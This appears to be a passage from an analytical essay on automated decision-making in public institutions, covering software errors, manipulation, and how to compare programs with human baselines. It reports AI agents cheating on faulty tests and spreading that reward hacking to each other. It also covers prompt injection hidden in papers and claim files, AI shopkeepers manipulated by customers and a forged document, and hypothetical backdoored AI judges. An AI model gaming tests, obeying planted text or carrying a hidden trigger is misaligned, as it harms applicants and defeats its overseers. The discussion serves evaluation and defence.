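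The law students introduced a different error. Bankruptcy can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", which courts interpret with some flexibility. Five of the six mixed teams replaced this standard with stricter tests that were easier to code. Many law students used the federal poverty line, for instance, although judges have cancelled the loans of people above it.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they would like to offer their tool to a court with too many cases, "for use in determining the outcome of court cases". Clerks without legal training would record its output as the official result. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists (79 percent) said yes, and none of the six law students did. In *DOGE Plan to Push AI Across the US Federal Government*, Green (2025) describes this result from his own study as comfort with the tool "replacing judges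 in bankruptcy court". The survey question was worded more mildly, in terms of reducing judges' workload, but the arrangement it described would effectively give the tool sole authority.

The participants were students who worked for a few hours, so professional teams should do better. But even a short list of test cases would have caught most of the wrong answers about combinations of debts. Three kinds of debt can occur in eight combinations, including none. A lawyer could write down the right advice for each in an afternoon, before seeing the program, and anyone could then compare that advice with the program's answers. The lawyer has to work from the statute, because test cases drawn from the programmer's flowchart will repeat its mistakes.

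### Acting on findings that nobody has checked

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency adopted a system called MiDAS in 2013 to detect fraud and to replace a third of its staff. According to people who later sued, the system looked for discrepancies in claimants' records and sent questionnaires to online accounts that many of them no longer used. If a claimant didn't answer, the system could find them guilty of fraud without an employee looking at the case.

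Green reports that suspected fraud rose fivefold and the agency's revenue 23-fold, but that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. Wrongly accused people spent years in litigation to get their money back, and some had a fraud charge on their record that kept them out of jobs.

The system may not have caught more fraud. If both figures describe the same accusations, then for every 20 people the agency used to accuse, it now accused 100, and only 7 of those accusations were correct. If at least 8 of the original 20 were correct, the old process caught more cheats.

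An agency that measures success by accusations or revenue cannot detect false accusations from those measures, because false accusations raise both. A caseworker who investigated 20 randomly chosen accusations before any letters went out could have expected to find about 19 of them wrong. The sudden fivefold rise in fraud findings was also a warning. Fraud can increase that quickly, but when the rise follows a switch to a new program, the program has more likely changed what counts as fraud.

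### Treating records as proof

The British Post Office's Horizon system was accounting software, built by a company that became part of Fujitsu, that recorded transactions in thousands of branches from 1999. It made no decisions about anyone, but when it showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster running the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in cases the Post Office itself brought.

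Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015 a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen did not respond properly, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving her with an apparent shortfall of £24,000. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024.

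English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. The sub-postmasters could rarely produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, individuals also had to disprove the software's findings, although the agencies had far more information and money. A better rule is that an institution must confirm an unexplained discrepancy from a separate source before acting on it. For the £8,000 transfer, that could have meant comparing the cash that left one branch with the cash that arrived at the other. The institution should also look for the same discrepancy elsewhere, since a fault in shared software is likely to affect more than one branch.

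Comparative tests can miss flaws in the underlying records because the software and the people may both rely on them. If a benefits agency's income data are wrong, its program and its caseworkers will make the same mistakes, and neither will look worse.

### When every office uses the same program

Sharing software changes who suffers from errors, even when it makes errors less common. Suppose a woman who qualifies for help can apply to three offices and needs only one to accept her. If each office wrongly refuses 5 percent of qualified applicants, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse her is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 percent. If the offices share a program that wrongly refuses 3 percent, all three refuse her whenever one does, so the chance is 3 percent, which is 240 times as high even though the program is more accurate than any of the offices.

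The comparison is too favorable to people, however, because human errors are not independent. Caseworkers go through the same training and use the same manual. Suppose that 1 percent of qualified applicants have an illness that every office misjudges, and that each office's overall error rate is still 5 percent. The chance that all three offices refuse the same applicant is then about 1 percent, and the chance with the shared program is only three times as high.

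| Who decides | Wrongly refused by all three | Wrongly refused by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Three offices, 5% error, independent | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Three offices, 5% error, with a shared blind spot for 1% of applicants | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| Three offices sharing one program, 3% error | 3% | 3% |

The last column matters if she needs approval from all three offices, for example to get a medical certificate, a benefit and a housing place. The shared program is then much better for her. Correlated errors do the most harm where one approval is enough and people rely on being able to try elsewhere.

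Economists and computer scientists call the use of one system by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can be the best choice for each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when they all use it.

Buying programs from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, compared with 33 percent if their errors had been random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common,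 but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The researchers then simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank 60 real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error. In a version of the market where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from.

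*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about events, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Shared training data from the internet is one likely reason. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models may fail together because some questions are hard, so how excessive their agreement looks depends on how much agreement one expected. This matters more for interpreting the correlation than for the applicant, who gets three refusals whether the models are alike or her case is difficult.

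Correlated errors also weaken the safeguard of having one AI model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. An institution that wants an independent check should test both systems on cases with known answers and measure how often they fail on the same ones.

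### Flaws that pass between AI agents

Some newer systems consist of many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision and can read each other's work. These agents can pick up faults from each other after the designers have finished. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty automatic test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code designed only to pass the faulty test, which counted as cheating.

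Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. When agents using the same model could see a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

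In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better when nobody had yet accepted the cheat. In a group of 80 agents exposed to one cheater, 61 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

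Vaid studied only programming tasks with a single faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a benefits office. In a similar case there, the agency's software might reject any file without a recent medical letter, and one agent might get a file through by putting a new date on an old letter. If other agents can read that file and see that it was accepted, they may do the same to thousands of claims.

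Evaluators who test agents one at a time would miss this, so they should test agents in the same groups, and with the same shared records, that the agency plans to use. They should also plant a few improperly accepted files to see how the agents respond. Limiting what agents can see may also help. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the rate was 39 percent.

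### Human noise and the value of repair

Defenders of software can reply that people make errors of all these kinds and are inconsistent as well. Psychologists call unwanted variation between judgments of the same case *noise*. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satirical essay that treats human decision-makers as a risky new technology, gives two examples. Software developers' estimates of how long the same project would take differed by a median of 71 percent. When pathologists unknowingly judged the severity of the same biopsy twice, their two answers had a correlation of only 0.63.

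Noise in human decisions can give a refused applicant a second chance with another caseworker, but it is most helpful to people who know how to ask again, and someone with a good case can lose by bad luck. It also makes human errors hard to study. If a caseworker refuses a claim on Monday that she would have granted on Tuesday, there may be no faulty rule to correct.

Because one repair to software reaches every decision, looking for its flaws can pay off even when checking a single claim does not. In a simple model from Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017), having a person check a decision is worthwhile when

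(1 − *a*)(*r* + *p*) > *c*

where *a* is the software's accuracy, *r* the benefit of a right decision, *p* the harm of a wrong one, and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose a benefits program is 97 percent accurate, turning a wrong decision into a right one is worth $2,000, and a check costs $80. The expected gain is 0.03 × $2,000, or $60, so checking every claim costs more than it gains.

That calculation assumes that a check corrects only the claim in question. Suppose one flaw causes a third of the program's errors, making its decisions wrong on 1 percent of claims. Checking 500 randomly chosen claims costs $40,000 and has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one that the flaw affected. If the agency decides 100,000 claims a year, repairing the flaw then prevents 1,000 wrong decisions a year, which is worth $2 million. If caseworkers who err 5 percent of the time decide the claims instead,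 checking 500 of their decisions finds about 25 mistakes. Correcting them is worth $50,000 but leaves nearly 5,000 others in place, unless the mistakes have a common cause that training can remove.

The advantage shrinks for rare flaws. If a flaw affects one claim in 10,000, a random sample of 500 has a 95 percent chance of containing no affected claims. Checkers also need a source for the right answer other than the software and its records, and must recognise when several errors have the same cause.

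The harder condition to meet is that someone with the power to repair the software must want to. The health algorithm is an encouraging example. Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed them in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients there had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Retraining the software with the same inputs to predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

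Robodebt's flaw was simpler to repair, since the agency only had to stop treating an annual average as proof of fortnightly earnings. Yet the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the government persisted until November 2019 despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government had counted on the money, and admitting the error meant giving it back. An institution can reduce this temptation by giving the power to suspend a program to someone whose budget does not depend on it. It should also record which version of the program made each decision, so that when it finds a flaw it can identify the people already harmed and reopen their cases.

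A repair to the software affects every decision at once, so any new flaw it introduces can spread just as widely. The agency should therefore rerun all its test cases after each change, including those the old version got right.

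## Checking for manipulation of the software

Software can also make errors because someone has deliberately manipulated it. According to the fallibility argument, a trick that works on a program once will usually work again. Language models are a partial exception, since they can answer the same question differently on different occasions, but a trick that works seven times in ten is still worth using. Applicants can also look for a trick by trial and error. A caseworker would grow suspicious of someone who applied thirty times with small changes, but a program won't flag the pattern unless its designers have built in a check.

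Secrecy gives limited protection. Suppose a program approves everyone who scores above a secret pass mark between 0 and 100. Someone who can send in invented applications and see the results can try a score of 50 first, then keep testing the middle of the remaining range. Each result halves that range, so seven applications are enough to find the pass mark to within a point.

People can manipulate a decision program in four main ways. Applicants can change what they submit, or plant text that a language model will read as an instruction. Employees and suppliers can tamper with the program, and whoever sets its objective can choose one that serves their own interests. An institution has to test for each of these deliberately, because hardly anyone will attack the program during a trial in which its decisions have no effect.

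### Applicants who fake a better score

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions program could use the number of books at home to predict success. Once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody reads, and if they do, the number of books no longer predicts success. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a model of applicants who respond to the rule used to judge them. The example illustrates *Goodhart's law*, a principle from financial policy that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their goal.

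The model is a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule *f* that gives each application 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The Contestant, whose true application is *x*, can submit a different one, *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises *f* by 2, so the Contestant cheats only if an acceptable application costs less than 2. The Jury needs a rule whose decision on *y* matches the correct decision on *x*, even though the Contestant chooses *y* in response to the rule.

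Suppose that approval is worth $1,000 to an applicant and that each extra point of score costs $50 to fake, so nobody will pay for more than 20 points. If the agency wants to approve people with true scores of at least 70 and sets the pass mark there, everyone with a true score between 50 and 70 gains by faking. The agency can respond by raising the pass mark to 90. Only people with true scores above 70 can then profit by faking their way up to 90, which restores the intended cut-off among fakers. But the agency now refuses an honest applicant with a score of 80.

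The table shows the effect on 1,000 applicants with true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, of whom 300 deserve approval.

| Pass mark | Share of those who would gain by faking that do so | Wrongly approved | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | Half | 100 | 0 |
| 70 | All | 200 | 0 |
| 90 | None | 0 | 200 |
| 90 | Half | 0 | 100 |
| 90 | All | 0 | 0 |

If half of these people fake, the agency makes 100 mistakes at every pass mark from 70 to 90. Raising the mark only shifts the harm from public funds to honest applicants. If fewer than half fake, raising it causes more mistakes. Even the last row, with no mistakes, is wasteful, because 200 people who deserve approval spend an average of $500 each on faking to get it.

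The example also assumes that faking costs everyone the same. If a consultant can fake scores for $25 a point, the consultant's clients can afford 40 points, and those with true scores above 50 will still clear the higher mark. The rule is designed to stop people like these clients, but it harms honest applicants and people who cannot pay a consultant.

It is usually better to make faking less worthwhile. One way is to use information that is hard to fake, such as an employer's payroll record in place of the applicant's own account. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change some features of a message, but removing a link to harmful software defeats the message's purpose. Their method estimates how hard or self-defeating each change would be, and it beat a standard spam filter even when there was only a little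 gaming and the estimates were off.

Another way is to check some of the approved claims. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) considers this option neglected. Suppose the agency audits a tenth of approvals, cancels any it finds were faked, and fines the applicant $4,000. A faked approval is then worth 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $4,000, or $500, so nobody will pay for more than 10 points. Honest applicants lose nothing as long as the audits are accurate.

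Where the cost has a simple form, such as a price per book, Hardt and colleagues found a fast method for finding a rule whose accuracy is as close as one likes to the best possible. For costs in general, they showed that even an approximately best rule is NP-hard to find, so no fast method exists unless P equals NP, which is an open question. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), under a similar assumption, fast methods can't even find a rule that no small adjustment would improve. An agency therefore shouldn't expect to work out in advance a rule that nobody can game, and will have to keep measuring how much people fake.

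### Text planted for a language model

A language model that assesses a claim receives the agency's instructions and the applicant's documents as text, and it cannot always distinguish them. If a medical letter contains an instruction to approve the claim, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Caseworkers who open the file may not notice the instruction, because it can be written in white letters on a white page.

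In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers that contained hidden instructions for any AI reviewer to praise the paper. Most were in computer science, and their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. One co-author, at the South Korean university KAIST, called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a way to expose reviewers who broke the rules by using AI.

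In 2026, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference, hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review, so that a review written by a language model would contain telltale phrases. They rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but used it anyway. This method could only catch reviewers whose AI followed the hidden instructions, so such instructions evidently still worked on many of the models in use that year.

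Evaluators can test fairly easily whether instructions planted in a file change the model's decisions. They take a few hundred files with known answers, add an instruction to a copy of each, and count how many decisions change. The agency can also limit the damage by having the model only fill in a form with facts such as the applicant's income and diagnosis. Ordinary code then applies the legal conditions and makes the decision. Planted text could still make the model enter a false income, but a caseworker can check the income against tax records.

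People who can talk to the software can manipulate it without hidden text. In 2025 Anthropic, an AI company, and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let a version of Anthropic's Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the experiment Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and they got some items free, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the model announced a plan to end discounts. It was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money over the course of the experiment.

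Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025, with newer models and an additional AI agent acting as the shop's chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money, but employees could still mislead it. In the same month, The Wall Street Journal described a similar machine in its own newsroom, which went more than $1,000 into debt after reporters persuaded it to give things away. When that machine also got an AI chief executive, a reporter produced a forged document saying the board had suspended the executive's powers. Both agents accepted the document and made everything free again.

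The customers in Project Vend were testing the software for fun, with the owners' consent, and the models are about a year old, so the trials are weak evidence of how easily newer models could be manipulated. But they suggest that adding a second AI to supervise the first is a poor safeguard if both accept the same forged document. A benefits agency could run a similar trial by paying people to try to get approvals they don't deserve, with a bonus for each success.

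### Tampering by insiders and suppliers

Volokh, whose proposal for AI judges came up earlier, thinks that critics should focus on practical dangers, especially hacking and what he calls *glitch exploiting*. He lists three kinds of hacker. Outsiders might break in and change the code. A rogue designer might build in a back door, a secret way to control the program, and sell access to it. Designers might also build one on their employer's orders, if the company often goes to court or its owner wants to control the legal system. His worst case is a Supreme Court of AI judges that rules normally until a case contains a particular cue, and then votes as the hackers want.

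Rerunning old cases to see whether the decisions have changed would not reveal such a cue, because none of the old cases would contain it. Reading the code helps with ordinary programs, and Volokh compares this to inspecting slot machines. But he expects successful AI judges to rely on machine learning, whose workings people cannot easily read. Auditors can also look at who wins. If one supplier's clients win far more often than similar litigants, the auditors have a reason to investigate even if they find nothing wrong in the code.

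Litigants can exploit glitches in a program without breaking into it. The program may have learned to give weight to a phrase that happened to appear in many winning briefs, and litigants who discover this can use the phrase. Publishing the program makes back doors harder to hide and lets an advocacy group check for racial bias without asking the government's permission. But it also lets a rich litigant try thousands of versions of an argument to find the best one, much as lawyers now rehearse in front of mock juries. A reasonable compromise might be to give auditors and advocacy groups unlimited access but limit and record everyone else's attempts, although a determined litigant could probably get around the limit.

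Volokh concludes that these risks are serious but don't rule out AI judges. He expects armies and security agencies to need AI that resists hacking, and courts to benefit from whatever they invent. Courts seem more likely to benefit from defenses against break-ins than from defenses against glitches, because an army can restrict who communicates with its systems, while a court has to read whatever the parties file.

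### Capturing the objective

A program can also make unwarranted decisions while working exactly as designed, if someone chose its objective to produce them. Suppose a minister who has promised savings tells the benefits agency to adjust its program until it refuses 10 percent more claims. Nobody has tampered with an applicant's file or broken into the system, but the program now refuses benefits to people who meet the legal conditions.

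*AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, gives an example from the United States. The Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up to cut costs, introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" and planned to use it to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. The essay argues that AI could help to find outdated rules impartially, but that the backers of this project wanted deregulation from the start, so the tool would act as their agent. It contrasts this with a nonpartisan revision of old laws in Ireland, which people carried out.

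An elected government is entitled to want fewer rules, and changing a program's objective is often legitimate. A change is a problem when outsiders can't see it or when it conflicts with the law the program is supposed to apply. The agency can guard against this by recording who changed each setting and why, then running last year's claims under the old and new settings and publishing how many decisions differ. If 4,000 more people would be refused under the new settings, the minister has to defend that increase in public.

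However, someone independent has to check the records. Schneier on Security recommends inspectors whose powers rest on law, but also notes that the administration had fired independent inspectors general. Inspectors offer weak protection against a government that can dismiss them at will.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has promoted software as a cure for corruption. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) describes how Diella began as a government chatbot in January 2025. Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a cabinet minister later that year and said it would eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate bids for public contracts. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026).

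In December 2025, prosecutors put AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. They accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging its tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Tirana Times reported that prosecutors also allege the suspects used violence and intimidation to make rival companies withdraw their appeals, so that preselected firms won. By August 2026, a court had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The director, the deputy and two technology company owners faced charges, but IntelliNews reported that none had been indicted. The investigation was still open in September, when ABC Color published *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) to mark Diella's first year in office.

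The prosecutors' case concerns the agency's purchasing, not tampering with the software, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. The case still matters to anyone who wants to use software against corruption because, if the allegations are true, the people responsible for the program were corrupt and could have changed it. Alfapress' *New York Times*, an Albanian summary of the American newspaper's reporting, mentions the worry that somebody could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence. It also quotes an academic who finds it encouraging that the government has not interfered in the investigation.

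In the alleged method, a company withdraws its appeal after a death threat, so the file contains no appeal. A program that evaluated the tender from that file would find nothing wrong, however secure its code, and neither would an honest official who had only the file. A program might notice that the same firms kept winning after their rivals withdrew, but somebody would then have to ask the rivals why they had withdrawn.

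Diella does not have sole authority. In Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*, Rama responds to fears of manipulation by promising that auditors will be able to trace every step and that committees of people will always make the final decision. On 7 October 2026, more than a year after Diella's appointment, the economy minister said that AI would start being used in procurement that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. On 17 November Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing in which everything passes through Diella, according to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026). Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella. Albania therefore provides no evidence yet on whether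 software reduces corruption in tenders. Rama's promise about auditors will mean little unless they are independent of the agency that runs the program.

### Bribed officials and manipulated software

Defenders of software can reply that people can be manipulated too. Volokh cites a book about Operation Greylord, an undercover investigation of Chicago's courts. According to the book, half the judges there in the 1970s and 1980s would take bribes or do as they were told. Litigants also exploit judges' biases by hiring a lawyer the judge likes, or by hinting at an opponent's race or religion. Software has no family to threaten or salary to worry about. However, Volokh thinks the danger may be greater with software, partly because one program decides so many cases and partly because its errors are less familiar. A charming lawyer probably has a modest effect on a judge, whereas a few odd words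 might reverse a program's decision.

Whether software is easier to corrupt than a caseworker depends partly on how many decisions the attacker wants to influence. Suppose a caseworker will approve a false claim for $500, while finding a trick that works on the agency's program costs $50,000. For ten claims, the trick costs $5,000 per claim, ten times as much as the bribe. The two cost the same at 100 claims, and at 2,000 the trick costs $25 per claim. Software is therefore better protected than a caseworker against a single dishonest applicant, but more exposed to organised fraud.

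The chance of detection differs too. At least two people know about a bribe, and either may talk, though both have good reasons not to. Someone who tricks a program needs no accomplice, but the trick remains in the file of every claim that uses it. If the agency audits a random 2 percent of approved claims and can recognise the trick, the fraudsters can expect 49 successes before it first catches them. At $1,000 a claim they earn $49,000, slightly less than they spent finding the trick. If the agency audits only one claim in 200, they can expect 199 successes and a large profit. To make such fraud unprofitable, the agency should audit a share of claims at least equal to the value of one claim divided by the cost of finding a trick.

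This calculation assumes that the agency stops the fraud as soon as it finds it. But repairing the program may take weeks, and fraudsters who file 100 claims a month would file another 200 during a two-month delay. The agency can avoid this by sending all similar claims to caseworkers on the day it discovers the trick. It can also search its past decisions for the same pattern and recover the money. Corrupt officials take longer to deal with, because prosecutors have to build a case against each of them, and someone then has to work out which of their thousands of decisions they sold. A back door is harder to deal with than other attacks on software, because it may leave no visible pattern in the files, and the people who would normally repair the program may have put it there.

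Scale matters much less for large contracts. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) reports that prosecutors indicted the country's deputy prime minister, alleging that she had manipulated the tender for a €190 million road tunnel. When one decision is worth that much, corrupting it can be profitable whether a person or a program makes it, and a random audit of 2 percent of contracts would probably miss it. A procurement office needs to investigate every large award and ask the losing bidders why they withdrew.

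## Choosing the human baseline and the measure of success

A program that has passed the checks for inherited flaws and manipulation may still make worse decisions than the people it would replace. To test this, evaluators need a *human baseline*, meaning the people and level of performance they compare the program with, and a measure of success that applies to both the program and the people. These choices can determine the result, because a program may outperform the average official but not the best one, or make fewer mistakes than officials do but cause more harm.

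### The Modified John Henry Test

In an American folk legend, John Henry hammers holes for explosives in railway tunnels. He races a steam drill, wins, and dies of the effort. Volokh borrowed the name for a test of AI judges and other software that does professional work. It has three steps:

1. The organisers pick about ten average performers in a field, such as translators or judges, and give them and the program the same ten or so tasks.
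2. Where nobody can score the work objectively, about ten experts grade it without knowing which contestant is the program.
3. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. Cautious organisers can require a large majority of the graders to agree.

Volokh requires software only to match average human performance, because that is what an institution gets when it hires people. John Henry's victory over the steam drill didn't help the other workers, since the railway could not have hired a whole team of men like him. But the average has to come from the right group. A company that employs first-rate translators for a billion-dollar deal should compare the program with them, and an AI candidate for the Supreme Court should be compared with experienced appeal judges.

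Stanford Law School has run a similar test. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports that 16 professors answered 40 contract law questions, then graded answers without knowing whether colleagues or language models had written them. The models won 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. However, they were acting as tutors, and a judge has to decide cases correctly as well as explain the law clearly.

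### Persuasion as the measure

For legal judgments, Volokh would have graders say which opinions persuade them. A grader can always say whether an opinion led them to accept its result, whereas people disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, and one person may find several answers defensible. He expects retired judges to be good graders because they have spent decades resisting professional persuaders.

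But a persuasive opinion can be wrong, so a test that counts persuasive opinions can favor the less accurate decision-maker. Suppose a human judge reaches the right result in 90 cases out of 100, and persuades the graders in 80 percent of those cases and 40 percent of the other 10. That makes 72 + 4, or 76 persuasive opinions. A program reaches the right result in only 70 cases, but it writes well enough to persuade the graders in 90 percent of those cases and 80 percent of the other 30. That makes 63 + 24, or 87 persuasive opinions, so the program wins the test despite reaching three times as many wrong results.

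Experience may protect graders from emotional appeals, but it protects them less from omissions. An opinion that ignores an awkward precedent can read better than one that tries to address it. Courts also receive more and more filings with AI-generated citations to cases that do not exist, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. Graders therefore need the whole case file and time to check the citations. The organisers could also have the program argue each side of the same case and show each grader only one version. If graders find both versions equally persuasive, they are grading the quality of the writing.

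For fact-finding, Volokh would test contestants against known answers instead of judging how persuasive they are. They would study recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later. He would also weight mistakes by seriousness, since an interpreter who turns "I didn't do it" into "I did it" does more damage than one who makes several small slips. Known answers are the better measure where they exist, as they do for most facts in a benefits claim. On questions that divide well-informed lawyers, persuading experienced judges may be the best available standard.

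### Average, best, panel or assisted

Suppose the benefits agency's program decides 3 percent of claims wrongly. Whether that is good enough depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Wrong decisions | Does the program do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Average caseworker | 5% | Yes |
| Best tenth of caseworkers | 2% | No |
| Majority vote of three average caseworkers, independent errors | 0.7% | No |
| The same panel, if all three misjudge the same 1% of claims | 1.5% | No |
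| Caseworker who sees the program's advice, corrects a third of its errors and overturns 1.5% of claims it got right | 3.5% | Yes |

The panel does best, but it needs three people for every claim. If the agency would never pay for that, the program should not have to beat the panel. Panels are still a good way to establish the right answers for a test.

Research on bail shows how much it can matter whether software is compared with average judges or the best ones. Conversable Economist quotes Sunstein's summary that algorithms outperform 90 percent of judges and are outperformed by the top 10 percent. The underlying study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined a large mid-Atlantic US city where bail judges see a risk score and a recommendation, which they can override. It therefore compares judges who have the software's advice with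 the software alone, and does not measure how judges perform without that advice.

The law in that city tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that a defendant misses court or is arrested for a new crime. This gave the researchers an agreed measure. For each judge they calculated

*D* = *M* − *A*

where *M* is the rate of misconduct among the people the judge released, and *A* is the rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A positive *D* means that the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate. Keeping the share equal matters because a judge who jails more people will usually see less misconduct among those released than an equally good predictor who jails fewer. The researchers had to estimate *A*, since nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done.

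Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent of its usual level. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent would have done at least as well by overriding it at random. The judges who beat the algorithm resembled their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm's score left out, while the weaker judges put more weight on factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

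The city should therefore let the algorithm decide if the baseline is the average judge, but not if it is the best tenth of judges. It could also let only judges with a good record override the algorithm. Seniority would not identify these judges, and a short record might mostly reflect luck. If a hundred caseworkers each have a true error rate of 5 percent, and the agency checks 200 decisions by each, the ten who look best will have made about six errors or fewer, an apparent error rate of 3 percent or less. An institution should therefore pick its best people on one set of cases and measure their performance on another.

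People who decide without software may soon be hard to find for a baseline. Surveys mentioned in Posner's lecture suggest that most US federal judges already use AI tools in some way. Evaluators should therefore record what help the human decision-makers had. They can also compare the program alone with the program plus a human editor, as Volokh suggests for legal briefs, to see whether the editor still improves the result.

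### Agreement and correctness

When correct decisions are hard to establish, an institution may report an *agreement rate* instead of accuracy, as Utah's trial of prescription software has done. This is the share of cases in which software and human reviewers reach the same decision, and it does not show who is right when they differ. Suppose a program and a benefits agency's reviewers separately approve or refuse the same 1,000 claims. Senior examiners could then work out the correct decisions and count the serious errors on each side, meaning those that leave a qualified person without an income.

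| | Claims | Program's errors (serious) | Reviewers' errors (serious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision | 970 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Different decisions | 30 | 18 (9) | 12 (2) |
| All claims | 1,000 | 22 (10) | 16 (3) |

The program and the reviewers agree on 97 percent of claims, but nine of the program's ten serious errors are in the other 3 percent, and it makes more than three times as many serious errors as the reviewers do. If the program had been right in all 30 disagreements, it would have made 4 errors and the reviewers 34, but the agreement rate would have been the same.

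An agreement rate does limit how far apart the two error rates can be. When the program and the reviewers agree, they are both right or both wrong, so at 97 percent agreement their error rates differ by at most 3 percentage points. If the reviewers err on 5 percent of claims, the program errs on between 2 and 8 percent. For the same reason, the examiners can find out which of the two errs more often by studying only the 30 disputed claims, ideally without knowing which decision was the program's. They should still check a sample of the other 970, because those include any errors that the program and the reviewers both made.

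### Grading software by human decisions

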